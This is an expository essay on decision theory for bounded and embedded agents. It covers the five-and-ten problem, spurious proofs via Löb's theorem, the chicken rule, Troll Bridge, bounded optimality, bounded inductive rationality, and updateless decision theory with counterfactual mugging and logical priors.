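Jennifer Carr raises a different objection. She argues that theories of bounded rationality give no principled way to decide which limits excuse a thinker. Slow processing and limited memory are supposed to excuse us, while wishful thinking and bias are not, and she thinks any line between the two groups is arbitrary. Thorstad answers that the limits that excuse us are those of our cognitive architecture, the fixed machinery on which our particular beliefs and methods run. That includes the capacity of working memory but not an inflated opinion of one's own driving. His proposal classifies most of Carr's examples as we would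 want. It would also excuse the walker for not knowing a remote digit of π, but not for overlooking a contradiction she could easily have found.

Thorstad holds the architecture fixed because we cannot change it at the moment of choice. That is true of people, but a program that can enlarge its own memory or rewrite its own search routine can change its architecture. For such an agent, he would need another way to decide which limits count as an excuse.

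## Comparing actions when the agent can reason about its own choice

The walker's decision table doesn't settle whether she will take her umbrella, so she can sensibly ask what would happen either way. An embedded agent that knows its own program may be able to work out what it will do. Every alternative then contradicts something it knows, but it still has to compare them.

### The five-and-ten problem

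Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty using an agent that can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about the money. Suppose the agent is certain that it will take the five. To calculate the expected utility of taking the ten, it needs the probability of each payoff given that it takes the ten. These probabilities are undefined, because calculating them means dividing by the probability of taking the ten, which is zero.

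Using proofs to avoid the division by zero can lead an agent to choose the smaller payoff. In one example, the agent is a program A that searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if A outputs 5, the payoff is $x$, and if A outputs 10, the payoff is $y$", where $x$ and $y$ can each be 0, 5 or 10. A outputs 5 if it finds a proof in which $x$ is greater than $y$, and 10 otherwise. The universe is a second program, U, which pays out whatever amount A outputs. If A searches for long enough, it always outputs 5.

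The explanation is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write $\Box P$ for "P is provable" in some formal system, such as Peano arithmetic. We might expect the system to prove $\Box P \to P$ for every sentence P, since whatever it proves ought to be true. Löb showed that it can do this only for sentences that it proves anyway. If the system proves that a proof of P would make P true, then it proves P:

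$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

Now let P be the sentence "if A outputs 5, the payoff is 5, and if A outputs 10, the payoff is 0".

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Then the agent's search eventually finds a proof with $x = 5$ and $y = 0$. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent outputs 5.
3. The universe pays what the agent took, so the payoff is 5, and the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not output 10. In logic, an "if" sentence with a false condition is true whatever follows, so the second half of P is true as well.
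5. So if P is provable, P is true. This argument used only the source code of the two programs, so the agent's own system can prove it.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the five dollars.

If an agent stops searching after a fixed time, the argument needs a version of the theorem that covers proofs of limited length, which Andrew Critch proved in 2016.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. The proof contains no error, and P is true. The agent's mistake, which longer thinking will not correct, is to treat "if I take the ten, I get nothing" as information about the ten-dollar bill. The sentence is true only because the agent does not take the ten.

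A different agent might search for any proofs about what its actions lead to, shortest first, and take the action they show to be better. It would get the ten dollars here, because it is easy to prove that taking each bill yields its face value. But if we replace the universe with a program that behaves identically and is harder to analyse, the proof of the true payoffs gets longer. The spurious proof stays about the same length, so the agent may find it first.

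People don't seem to have this problem. Someone who knows she will take the ten may have strange beliefs about what taking the five would involve, such as that she would have to be blind, but these are harmless because she still thinks the five is worse. The proof-searching agent's strange belief is about the better option, so it can lead the agent to choose the worse one.

### Making the agent unsure of its choice

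One response is that no real agent can be certain of its own behaviour, if only because its hardware might fail. This avoids 0/0 but doesn't guarantee sensible comparisons. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the path on the left. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and many other things would go wrong, so it expects the right-hand path to be terrible. If that is why it goes left, its uncertainty about the hardware has led it to make a mistake.

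A more deliberate repair is the *chicken rule*. Before doing anything else, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action immediately. As long as the agent's formal system is consistent, the system can never prove which action the agent will take. The derivation above fails at step 2, because even if P is provable, the agent might first find a proof that it won't output 10, and therefore output 10. To rule this out, the system would have to prove that it contains no such proof. An inconsistent system proves everything, so the system would in effect be proving its own consistency, which no consistent system of this kind can do.

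A related rule for agents that learn is *epsilon-exploration*, where the agent takes each action with some small probability ε, at moments it cannot predict. If it faces similar choices often enough, it learns what the ten-dollar bill is worth by taking it. But it learns only the results of taking an action *unpredictably*. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read her source code. If she steals only as a rare random experiment, she might go unpunished, because the interviewer could not have predicted the theft or regards it as a one-off, and she would learn that stealing benefits her. If she then adopted stealing as a policy, the interviewer would see this in her code and not hire her.

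Without either rule, an agent can fail even if it uses a logical inductor, whose prices no efficient trader can exploit. Suppose the agent uses the inductor to estimate the payoff of each bill, conditional on taking it, and takes the bill with the higher estimate. With some logical inductors, the agent ends up always taking the five. This can happen if a trader who holds most of the money in the market bets that the payoff will be close to zero if the agent takes the ten. The market cancels these bets whenever the agent takes the five. Because the bets keep the estimate for the ten low, the agent keeps taking the five and the trader never loses money. The market still satisfies the definition of a logical inductor, because nobody can profit from correcting the price when bets on it are always cancelled.

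Exploration settles those bets, and the agent then takes the ten in nearly every round. But exploration also brings back the security guard's problem. Suppose the agent receives the bill it takes plus a bonus of 100 dollars times the probability its inductor assigned, just before the choice, to its taking the five. If it explores 1% of the time and otherwise takes the ten, it earns about 11 dollars a round. If it explored just as often and otherwise took the five, it would earn about 104. It never learns this, because the bonus is already fixed whenever it explores, and taking the ten always earns five dollars more than taking the five.

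### Troll Bridge

In *Troll Bridge*, Demski presents a harder test for these repairs and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. Crossing safely is worth 10, an explosion −10, and walking through the stream instead 0. In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses and its formal system is inconsistent. The agent tries to prove what each action would lead to and takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove.

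Let Q be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". Suppose the system proves Q and the agent crosses anyway. The agent crosses only when the system has proved that the payoff for crossing is 10 or 0, so the system has now proved two different payoffs for crossing. A consistent system could prove both only if the agent did not cross. Since the agent did cross, the system is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10. So if Q is provable, Q is true, and by Löb's theorem Q is provable. The agent finds the proof and walks through the stream instead.

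The agent's refusal to cross is understandable, since it acts only on proofs and cannot prove that its own system is consistent. But its reasoning bothers Demski, who thinks the agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed. Instead, it is certain of an explosion, as though its choice could make arithmetic inconsistent.

The same reasoning leads to a bad choice when the agent uses probabilities. Suppose the agent gives probability 0 to anything its system refutes. It crosses if its probability of crossing is 0, which is a form of the chicken rule, and otherwise it maximises expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. If the system proved that crossing has utility −10, the agent would prefer the stream, so only the chicken rule could make it cross, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the system therefore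 does prove that crossing has utility −10. An agent that put the risk of an explosion at 1% ought to value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. This agent values it at −10, and would still refuse to cross if an explosion had a utility of only minus one millionth.

Forced exploration doesn't help if the troll also counts a random experiment as a dumb reason, because a similar argument applies. Demski claims that even an exploring agent that uses a logical inductor eventually stops crossing. It may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, until it finds the Löbian argument. He omits the proof, so this claim is less secure than the other results.

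One reader of the post thought the logical agent's reasoning was sane, because if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. That would require proving its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski agrees that the reasoning isn't obviously pathological, but compares it to a bad way of thinking about chess. Suppose a player can force checkmate by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players endanger their queens, that a poor player would bungle the rest of the game, and that the move is therefore a mistake. She rejects the move because she assumes it would show she is a poor player, without considering its effect on the game. This reply is more convincing for the probabilistic agent, which is supposed to be able to take a calculated risk.

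The example is also an objection to evidential decision theory, because the agent treats its own action as evidence about whether something is wrong with the agent. A learning program that doesn't reason about proofs can cross the bridge if it starts out optimistic enough. Agents that do reason about proofs face what Demski describes as a catch-22, because the chicken rule protects them from spurious proofs but leaves them open to the argument about the bridge. He leaves open whether a full theory of logically impossible alternatives would solve both problems, or whether Troll Bridge is too hard.

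### Choosing the program from outside

Someone who writes the agent's program doesn't face these puzzles. She can compare a program that takes the five with one that takes the ten and see that the second earns more, without imagining a program doing something other than what it does. In the logical version of the bridge problem, if she trusts arithmetic, she can install a program that crosses without trying to prove anything.

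Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, turn this point of view into a definition of rationality for machines with limited computing power. They reject the standard of always taking the best action, because finding it takes time. Finding the best action eventually isn't good enough either, since a chess program could take $10^{50}$ times too long to choose a move. Requiring the agent to choose the best amount of thinking for each decision doesn't solve the problem, because that choice also takes thought and is often harder than the original decision. The agent would then have to decide how long to spend on that choice, and so on without end.

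Their alternative is *bounded optimality*. Let $M$ be a machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ the set of programs it can run, and $\mathbf{E}$ a set of environments with a probability for each. The value $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ of a program $l$ is the average utility of the histories that result from running it on that machine. A bounded-optimal agent runs

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

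A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many chess programs, so at least one of them has the best expected score under tournament conditions against a given population of opponents. Any such program is bounded-optimal for the machine, even if longer analysis would often find better moves.

This ends the regress because a program's value already accounts for the time it spends thinking. Russell and Subramanian give an example with three decision procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is known to be six seconds away, the best program runs only the five-second procedure. If the deadline is instead equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, the machine must use the best answer it has when the deadline arrives. If it runs the procedures in order, it has a 50% chance of being interrupted between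 2 and 7 seconds, with an answer worth 0.2, and a 30% chance of being interrupted later, with an answer worth 0.5, so the expected value is 0.25. Running only the seven-second procedure gives 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The designer makes this comparison before the machine starts, so the machine never has to.

Russell and Subramanian keep the machine separate from its environment. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove the separation in two stages. First they put the agent's code and memory where the environment can read and alter them. Then they let the environment itself carry out the agent's computations. An agent can no longer have more computing power than its world provides, and the theory needs no separate time limit. The optimal agent is

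$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde{l}}} V(\pi_1)$$

$$V(\pi_{<t}) := \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here $\pi_1$ is the initial program, at most $\tilde{l}$ bits long, and $\pi_t$ is what it has become by step $t$. The designers' model of the world, $\rho$, gives the probability of each next state given the earlier ones. The utility function $u$ scores the history so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight given to step $t$. This formula maximizes only over the initial program, whereas the formula for AIXI has a maximum at every step because AIXI makes a choice at every step. After the initial program is chosen, the formula sums over what the world might do, which includes what the agent "decides".

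Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The agent is a small block of cells containing a pattern they call its heart. Utility is 1 at each step while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns from elsewhere on the grid can destroy the heart, so the best initial block may have to learn about its surroundings and dodge these patterns. The block need not contain a representation of the utility function. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the processes that write the initial program, such as its programmers, make genuine choices.

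This is a coherent standard, but an agent cannot use it to make a decision. The maximisation requires a probability distribution over environments and an enormous search through programs, both of which the designer must supply. Demski and Garrabrant object that the approach relies on a kind of super-intelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside, whereas an embedded agent must reason from inside the world. Real designers are inside the world too, and if something in it predicts which program they will install, they face the same kind of problem that the agent did.

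### Promises, tests and estimates

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, consider an agent that faces an endless sequence of decisions. Each time, it picks one of finitely many options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory assigns no reward to the options the agent did not take, so the agent cannot be wrong about what would have happened if it had taken them.

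With each choice, the agent states an *estimate* $e_t$ of the reward $r_t$ it will receive. It also considers a set of *hypotheses*, such as all the programs that run within some time limit. In each round, each hypothesis gives a recommended option and a promised reward $p_t$. The agent *rejects* a hypothesis in any round where $p_t > e_t$. To *test* a hypothesis, the agent takes the recommended option and counts that round towards the hypothesis's record, which is the sum of $r_t - p_t$ over all its tests.

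A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than its rewards. The average of $e_t - r_t$ over the first $T$ rounds has no positive limit, however far out one looks.
- **Coverage.** For every hypothesis in the set, either the agent rejects it only finitely many times, or its record in the rounds where the agent rejects it falls towards minus infinity.

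The agent could satisfy the first condition alone by taking the five forever and estimating its value correctly, but coverage prevents this. Suppose five dollars is a reward of 0.5 and ten is a reward of 1, and one hypothesis recommends the ten and promises 1. An agent that always estimates 0.5 rejects this hypothesis in every round. To justify this, it would have to test the hypothesis and receive less than promised, but every test yields exactly the promised reward. The agent therefore cannot keep a false belief about the ten indefinitely by never testing it.

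Oesterheld and colleagues construct such agents using an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and collects the actual reward. Every hypothesis also receives an allowance, which shrinks over time but adds up to infinity, so even a hypothesis with a bad record eventually gets another chance.

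In a small example with two hypotheses, T recommends taking the ten and cautiously promises 0.8, while F recommends taking the five and falsely promises 0.9. Each receives an allowance of $1/t$ just before round $t$. T always has enough wealth to bid 0.8.

| Round | F's wealth | F's bid | Winner | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | F | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.90 | F | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 0.90 | F | 0.5 |
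| 4 | 0.88 | 0.88 | F | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | T | 1 |
| 6 | 0.87 | 0.87 | F | 0.5 |

F loses money whenever it wins, and by round 5 it can no longer outbid T. Its allowance then lets it win again at ever longer intervals, starting with rounds 6, 9, 13, 18, 25 and 34. In the first hundred rounds F wins 13 times, and its record falls to 13 × (0.5 − 0.9) = −5.2. The agent's average reward is 0.935 and its average estimate is about 0.81, so the agent is not overestimating. The fraction of rounds in which the agent takes the five approaches zero over time.

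### What the theorems guarantee

Such an agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. If it had only the same amount, one of the hypotheses could be a program that works out what the agent will do, recommends a different action and predicts a reward of 1 for it. The agent would repeatedly reject this hypothesis without ever testing it.

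Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that if some option reliably gives at least a certain reward, and an efficient program can identify the option and the amount, the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of those amounts. They apply this to a problem that a logically omniscient agent cannot solve. One option gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knew its choice in advance would always prefer the other option, so no deterministic agent can both know its choice and choose optimally. The inductive agent learns to choose the first option in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

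A similar theorem covers options whose payoffs are fixed but unpredictable. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure payment and a payment equal to some remote binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1. If the digits look random to any program with the agent's computing power, the agent learns to take the sure payment when it is more than 0.5 and to bet on the digit when it is less.

In Newcomb's problem, these agents learn to take one box. If the predictor is reliable, a hypothesis that recommends taking only the opaque box and estimates the reward at nearly a million dollars proves accurate every time the agent tests it. Oesterheld and colleagues say that their agents generally choose what evidential decision theory recommends in such cases, although the agents don't calculate conditional probabilities. Causal decision theorists already accept that one-boxers end up richer, so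 this result does not settle their dispute with evidential decision theorists.

The usual alternative in the study of learning is to minimise *regret*, the difference between the reward an agent received and the best it could have received. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this can work badly when rewards depend on the agent's own choice probabilities. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent takes option 1. Option 1 gives a reward of $1/4 + p/2$, and option 2 gives $p/4$ more. An agent that always takes option 1 receives 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because option 2 would have given 1. Always taking option 2 eliminates the regret but lowers the reward to 0.25.

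### Games between such agents

When two boundedly rational inductive agents play a game repeatedly, each learns to earn at least its *maximin* payoff, the most it can guarantee itself with a single fixed action whatever the other does. For any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, there are two such agents whose play settles arbitrarily close to it.

In one prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 0.75 if both cooperate and 0.25 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player 0. Steady cooperation gives each player more than the maximin payoff of 0.25, so it is among the possible outcomes. This is surprising because the agents care only about the current round's reward, so fear of retaliation can't explain their cooperation.

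In the proof, the agents cooperate in most rounds and test no hypotheses. In occasional rounds, one agent tests an action while the other plays whatever is worst for the tester. A hypothesis that recommends defection and predicts a reward of 0.9 is therefore tested only when the other agent also defects. Each test yields only 0.25, and these repeated shortfalls justify the agent in rejecting the hypothesis.

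The result shows only that cooperation is compatible with the two conditions. Something close to mutual defection is also compatible with them, and two agents built separately might settle on that instead. The cooperating pair also depends on a carefully coordinated schedule that synchronises each agent's experiments with the other's responses, which the definition does not require. The security guard drew the wrong lesson because her experiments were unpredictable.

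### Choices that occur only once

The guarantees hold only in the limit, as do those for logical induction. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this because they think no theory could specify the best use of ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem, or the right odds for a bet on Goldbach's conjecture.

The agents are also designed to judge each choice only by its immediate reward, so they will not learn to avoid an option that gives a reward of 0.9 today and leaves only worthless options from tomorrow. Learning by testing requires the agent to survive its mistakes. Discredited hypotheses keep getting another chance in the auction, which does little harm when the agent is choosing between banknotes but could be fatal when it is crossing a bridge.

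The theory gives no guidance on a choice that is unlike any the agent has faced and will never recur. Bounded optimality does apply to a single decision, since one can ask which program would do best in it. But the answer depends on the designer's probabilities, and an agent that has to make the decision itself has no method for doing so.

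## Acting on a policy chosen in advance

In Russell and Subramanian's account, a designer chooses the program before the machine starts. An agent that can rewrite its own program can do some of this choosing itself. If it uses causal or evidential decision theory, it will sometimes want to replace that theory with a different decision rule. Updateless decision theory (UDT) came out of attempts to describe an agent that has no reason to replace its own rule.

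### Counterfactual mugging

The best-known argument for UDT uses a problem from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega is a being who never lies and can predict anyone's choices. He tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for 10 dollars. If it lands tails, he works out whether she would have paid on heads, and gives her 100 dollars if she would have. He explains all this only after the toss, tells her that the coin landed heads, and asks for the money. (Nesov's own stakes were 100 and 10,000 dollars. The smaller sums come from Demski and colleagues.)

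A policy of paying has an expected gain of 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = 45 dollars, while a policy of refusing gains nothing. If Omega had explained the game before the toss, the agent would have signed a contract to pay. But once she conditions on the coin having landed heads, tails has probability zero and paying only costs her 10 dollars, so causal and evidential agents both refuse.

Nesov's readers disagreed about whether they should pay. One imagined Omega telling the agent that the coin had landed tails, and that he would have given her the reward if his simulation of her had paid. She would then wish she were the sort of person who pays, and before the toss this case was as likely as the one in which she is asked to pay. Another replied that the toss is over and will never be repeated, so paying cannot improve her chances of anything. The two agree on the facts but differ over whether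 to judge the act by what she knows now or the policy by what she knew before the toss.

### Why an agent would change its own rule

LessWrong's reference article *Updateless Decision Theory* defines an agent as *dynamically inconsistent* if, when she can commit herself early, she sometimes strictly prefers a different choice from the one she would make at the time. Someone who sets an early alarm and then keeps snoozing it is inconsistent in this way. An agent who can edit her own program can commit herself by changing the rule she will use to make the later choice.

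When she would commit to paying depends on how she thinks about Omega's prediction, which we can picture as a simulated copy of her. An evidential agent will commit at any time until she learns how the coin landed, because she treats her decision as evidence of what the copy does. A causal agent will commit only before Omega makes the copy, while her decision can still affect it. After that she refuses, even if the coin hasn't landed.

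So a causal agent who could rewrite herself on Monday would install a rule to pay any Omega who copied her after Monday and refuse any who copied her earlier. Similarly, she would arrange to take one box in Newcomb's problem only if the predictor examined her after the rewrite. Either kind of agent might also pay if she suspected that she was the copy, since a copy that pays earns the original 100 dollars.

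Self-modification is risky, and a commitment covers only the situations an agent foresees. Nesov's agent hears about the game too late to commit to paying. To get the 45 dollars on average, she needs a rule that makes her pay without an earlier commitment.

### Dai's two formulas

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposes such a rule. Dai treats the agent as a subroutine that receives all its memories and sensory data as input, and the world as a program that calls this subroutine, possibly in several places. The agent works out how the world program would run for each output the subroutine could return on the present input, then returns the output with the best expected result. Omega's prediction also depends on what the subroutine returns, so the agent takes the prediction into account.

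Demski and colleagues express the rule as follows. Let $p$ be the agent's prior, $u$ its utility, and $A_o$ the set of actions available after observation $o$. The agent's policy $\pi^*$ assigns an action to every observation. An evidential agent picks the action $a$ that maximises $E_p(u \mid o,\ \pi^*(o) = a)$. UDT 1.0 does not condition on the observation:

$$\pi^*(o) := \arg\max_{a \in A_o} E_p(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a)$$

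The observation still determines which choice the agent is making, but it no longer removes any possibilities from the average. In the mugging, the average covers both sides of the coin, so with a fair coin paying is worth 45 dollars and refusing is worth 0. If the coin lands heads with probability $h$, paying is worth $100(1-h) - 10h$ dollars, which is positive only when $h$ is below 10/11, so an updateless agent also refuses when $h$ is higher than that.

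An agent that never updates can still respond to evidence. In one of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and a logarithmic rule scores its forecasts. The policy with the best average score is to state the proportion of red among the remaining balls, which is 5/10 at first and 4/9 if the first ball was red. A Bayesian would reach the same probabilities by conditioning.

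UDT 1.0 picks one action at a time, so an agent using it may fail to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of doing so, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets 10 dollars for pressing green both times, 5 dollars for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. Suppose its prior assigns probability $g$ to pressing green on the other occasion, whatever it presses on this one. The expected payoff is then $10g$ dollars for green and $5(1-g)$ dollars for red, so the agent presses red if $g$ is below one third. It may press red both times and get 5 dollars instead of 10.

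Dai noticed this kind of failure and in 2010 proposed a correction, UDT 1.1, which compares whole policies from the set $\Pi$ of all those available:

$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} E_p(u \mid \pi^* = \pi)$$

Pressing green both times is the best policy, so the agent presses green. A UDT 1.0 agent would also press green if it weren't told which attempt this was, because its single choice would then cover both attempts.

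McAllister (2011) points out in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* that because the maximisation in UDT 1.1 uses no input, the agent can do it once, remember the best policy and look up its answers from then on. But with two actions and 100 possible observations, there are $2^{100}$ policies to compare. Demski and colleagues think it is not feasible to build powerful agents that settle every response in one big computation, so they find UDT 1.0 more promising, even though they have to assume that the agent avoids traps like the two buttons. In working notes from October 2025, Demski explores letting the agent's separate instances communicate, though his first proof sketch was wrong.

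### How much depends on the prior

Paying Omega still strikes many people as absurd. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* interprets the payment as something like cooperation between the agent and her past self. This interpretation gives the same recommendations while leaving ordinary decision theory unchanged, and a causal theorist could accept it. But Nesov's agent never promised to pay, and the past self she would be cooperating with had never considered the question.

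A reader of Nesov's post raised a different difficulty by inventing No-mega, who rewards people who would refuse Omega. Suppose the reward is 100 dollars and the agent assigns prior probability $q$ to meeting No-mega and $1-q$ to meeting Omega. A policy of paying is worth $45(1-q)$ dollars and a policy of refusing is worth $100q$, so she should pay only if $q$ is below 9/29, or about 31%. No-mega still matters to an updateless agent after Omega has turned up, because she never discards the possibilities that her observations rule out.

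Defenders of paying answer that some third being might just as easily reward those who *would* pay, so the two roughly cancel. This is a fair answer about imaginary beings, but it assumes a sensible prior, which an agent with limited time to think may not have.

### When the coin is a digit of π

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin with a mathematical fact. Omega asks for the money because the 10,000th decimal digit of π is even (it is an 8), and would have offered the reward if the digit had been odd. To someone who has not calculated the digit, whether it is even or odd is much like a coin toss.

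Omega's task is harder. Suppose he uses the next digit, which is 5, and has to work out whether the agent would have paid if it had been even. He can't find out by predicting what she will actually do, since she may calculate the digit and find that it is odd. Nesov's solution is for Omega to find the place where her program tests the digit, replace the result with "even", and run the rest. If the altered program pays, the agent gets her reward.

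One reader objected that there is no objective answer to what a given program would do if mathematics were different. Omega's answer would then depend on how his own program works, and an agent who knew the details would rewrite herself to fit them. The same reader noted that there is an answer to what the agent would do if someone *told* her that the digit was even, which Omega can find by running her program on that input.

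The reader also asked whether Nesov would pay if Omega had used the parity of 0 instead of a digit of π. Nesov thinks the method extends to such cases but is harder to apply. Knowledge about a remote digit enters the agent's reasoning at one identifiable point, but the fact that 1 is odd affects so much of that reasoning that there is no obvious way to remove it.

Readers of a 2012 post, *Should logical probabilities be updateless too*, considered another method, in which Omega compares the shortest proof that "if the digit is even, the agent pays" with the shortest proof that "if the digit is even, she doesn't", and goes by the shorter one. When the digit is odd, both sentences are true, like the spurious ones in the five-and-ten problem. But if the agent's program is simple and the digit is hard to compute, a proof based on her program will be much shorter than one based on computing the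 digit of π. The method fails when there is a quick way to prove whether the digit is even or odd, and one reader asked why the agent should do worse because of that.

### Choosing a state of ignorance

Even if Omega has an acceptable method, the agent must still decide which of its states of knowledge to base its choice on. The 2012 post considers a programmer who does not know whether the millionth digit of π is even. She is writing an agent that will face Omega, and she expects it to be able to compute the digit. From her point of view, making the agent pay is a good bet at even odds. But when the agent later faces Omega and has a proof that the digit is even, handing over the money looks to it like paying because 2 + 2 = 4.

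*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) suggests that the agent should inherit a "logical prior" from its creators, who couldn't do certain calculations, and should act on their ignorance. The agent would then pay Omega when the problem depends on a digit of π, but if offered an ordinary bet on the same digit, it would calculate the digit and bet accordingly.

This proposal works if the creators' uncertainty is reasonable, with each parity at about 50%. A logical inductor's earliest beliefs need not be, because its prices on any one day can be almost anything, as the day-23 result showed. If the inductor starts with a price of 0.95 for "the digit is even", then by the 10/11 rule the agent should refuse Omega forever, for no good reason. If the agent instead waits until its prices are sensible, it may have calculated the digit by then, and it will refuse for that reason.

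Demski looked for a way around this in two posts in 2017. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* assumes we have a trustworthy account of what would have happened if the agent had followed another strategy, and uses it as a substitute for updatelessness. Producing such an account is the unsolved problem behind the five-and-ten case. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* takes a more practical approach, in which the agent runs a logical inductor briefly and uses its prices to choose a policy. The policy then determines how the agent uses the results of running the inductor for longer.

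If the inductor has reached about 50% on the digit by the end of the short run, it chooses to pay Omega. For an ordinary bet, it chooses to follow the later prices. Demski himself doubted that this method would give the insight one would want from a real solution. The method also leaves open how long the short run should be, which restates the original question about the agent's state of ignorance.

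*Logically updateless decision-making* (2023), by Martín Soto and Demski, sets out further conditions on an agent's beliefs under which a version of UDT can be defined. Two years later, Demski and his co-authors wrote that this version was not very good. It also did not yield the theorem about self-trust that they wanted.

### Updating when it pays

Demski and colleagues (2025) propose that a bad prior should do little harm when better information arrives. An updateless agent should act as if it had updated whenever that is to its advantage. They illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is initially equally likely. Omega lets the agent watch some demonstration tosses before the one that counts.

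In Version A, if the deciding toss lands tails, Omega asks what the agent would have done on heads *after seeing the same demonstration*. In Version B, he gives her the 100 dollars with probability equal to her total probability of paying across all the demonstrations she might have seen.

Suppose there are ten demonstration tosses and all of them land heads. The probability of heads on the next toss is then 11/12, which is just above 10/11. From the prior, the probability of ten heads in a row is 1/11, and that of eleven is 1/12. Compare a policy of always paying with one that makes an exception after ten heads:

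- The exception saves 10 dollars with probability 1/12, or 83 cents on average.
- In Version A, it forfeits 100 dollars if the eleventh toss lands tails. This has a probability of 1/11 − 1/12 = 1/132, so the exception costs 76 cents on average.
- In Version B, it lowers the chance of a reward by 1/11 whenever the deciding toss lands tails, whatever the demonstration showed. The overall probability of tails is one half, so the exception costs about 4.55 dollars on average.

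In Version A the agent therefore refuses to pay after ten heads, as someone who had learned from the demonstration would, and in Version B she pays regardless. UDT 1.1 gives both answers unmodified. The agent behaves as if she had updated on exactly the information Omega takes into account when he considers what she would have done.

The general condition comes from splitting an expectation over the possible observations $O'$:

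$$E_p(u \mid \varphi) = \sum_{o \in O'} p(o \mid \varphi)\, E_p(u \mid \varphi, o)$$

Here $\varphi$ is the claim that the agent takes some action in one branch. If $\varphi$ negligibly affects the probabilities of the branches and the expected utility in all the others, her choice depends only on that branch, and she acts as if she had updated. She acts differently only if her prior gives her a reason to, such as a belief that Omega is simulating her.

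Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat its own calculations the same way. They don't yet know how to do this, partly because it isn't obvious what should count as an observation when the agent is only thinking.

### Beliefs as observations

An agent's beliefs change as it thinks, even without new data. Demski and colleagues therefore replace the observation with the agent's entire belief state, which is a list of prices for sentences, so a policy assigns an action to each list the agent might have. To evaluate such a policy, UDT needs a probability for each list. A logical inductor does not provide these probabilities, because it prices only finitely many sentences each day, and a sentence that states all of a day's prices is far longer than any sentence it prices that day.

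Sam Eisenstat's unpublished *Bayesian logical induction*, which Demski and colleagues describe in an appendix, fills this gap. It starts with a logical inductor $\mathbb{Q}$ whose prices already respect "and", "or" and "not" on every day, and builds a second one, $\mathbb{P}$. For "small" sentences, which traders are already buying and selling, $\mathbb{P}$ copies the prices of $\mathbb{Q}$ with some rounding. Eisenstat can freely choose the prices of "large" sentences, including those that state a whole future price list, because $\mathbb{P}$ remains a logical inductor regardless.

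He imposes two main conditions. If $\mathbb{P}$ conditions on the claim that tomorrow's list will be $L$, its credence in any sentence $\varphi$ must equal the price that $L$ gives it, $L[\varphi]$. Today's credence must also be the average of tomorrow's possible prices:

$$\mathbb{P}_{n-1}(\varphi) = \sum_{L} \mathbb{P}_{n-1}(\mathbb{Q}_n = L)\; L[\varphi]$$

Suppose that "the digit is even" has a price of 0.5 today, and that tomorrow's list will price it at either 0.9 or 0.3. Then $\mathbb{P}$ has to give the list with 0.9 a probability of one third, since 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.5. If that list arrives, $\mathbb{P}$ moves to 0.9 by conditioning on it, which is a Bayesian update, whereas the same change in $\mathbb{Q}$ was not. An updateless agent can therefore choose in advance what to do if it comes to believe that the digit is even, and can weigh that case by its probability.

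The conditions are too weak, because they also allow $\mathbb{P}$ to assign probability 1 to tomorrow's prices being the same as today's. Any change in price would then have probability zero, and the agent could not condition on it. UDT also needs sensible beliefs about what would happen if the agent took a given action in a given belief state, and sentences about this are large too.

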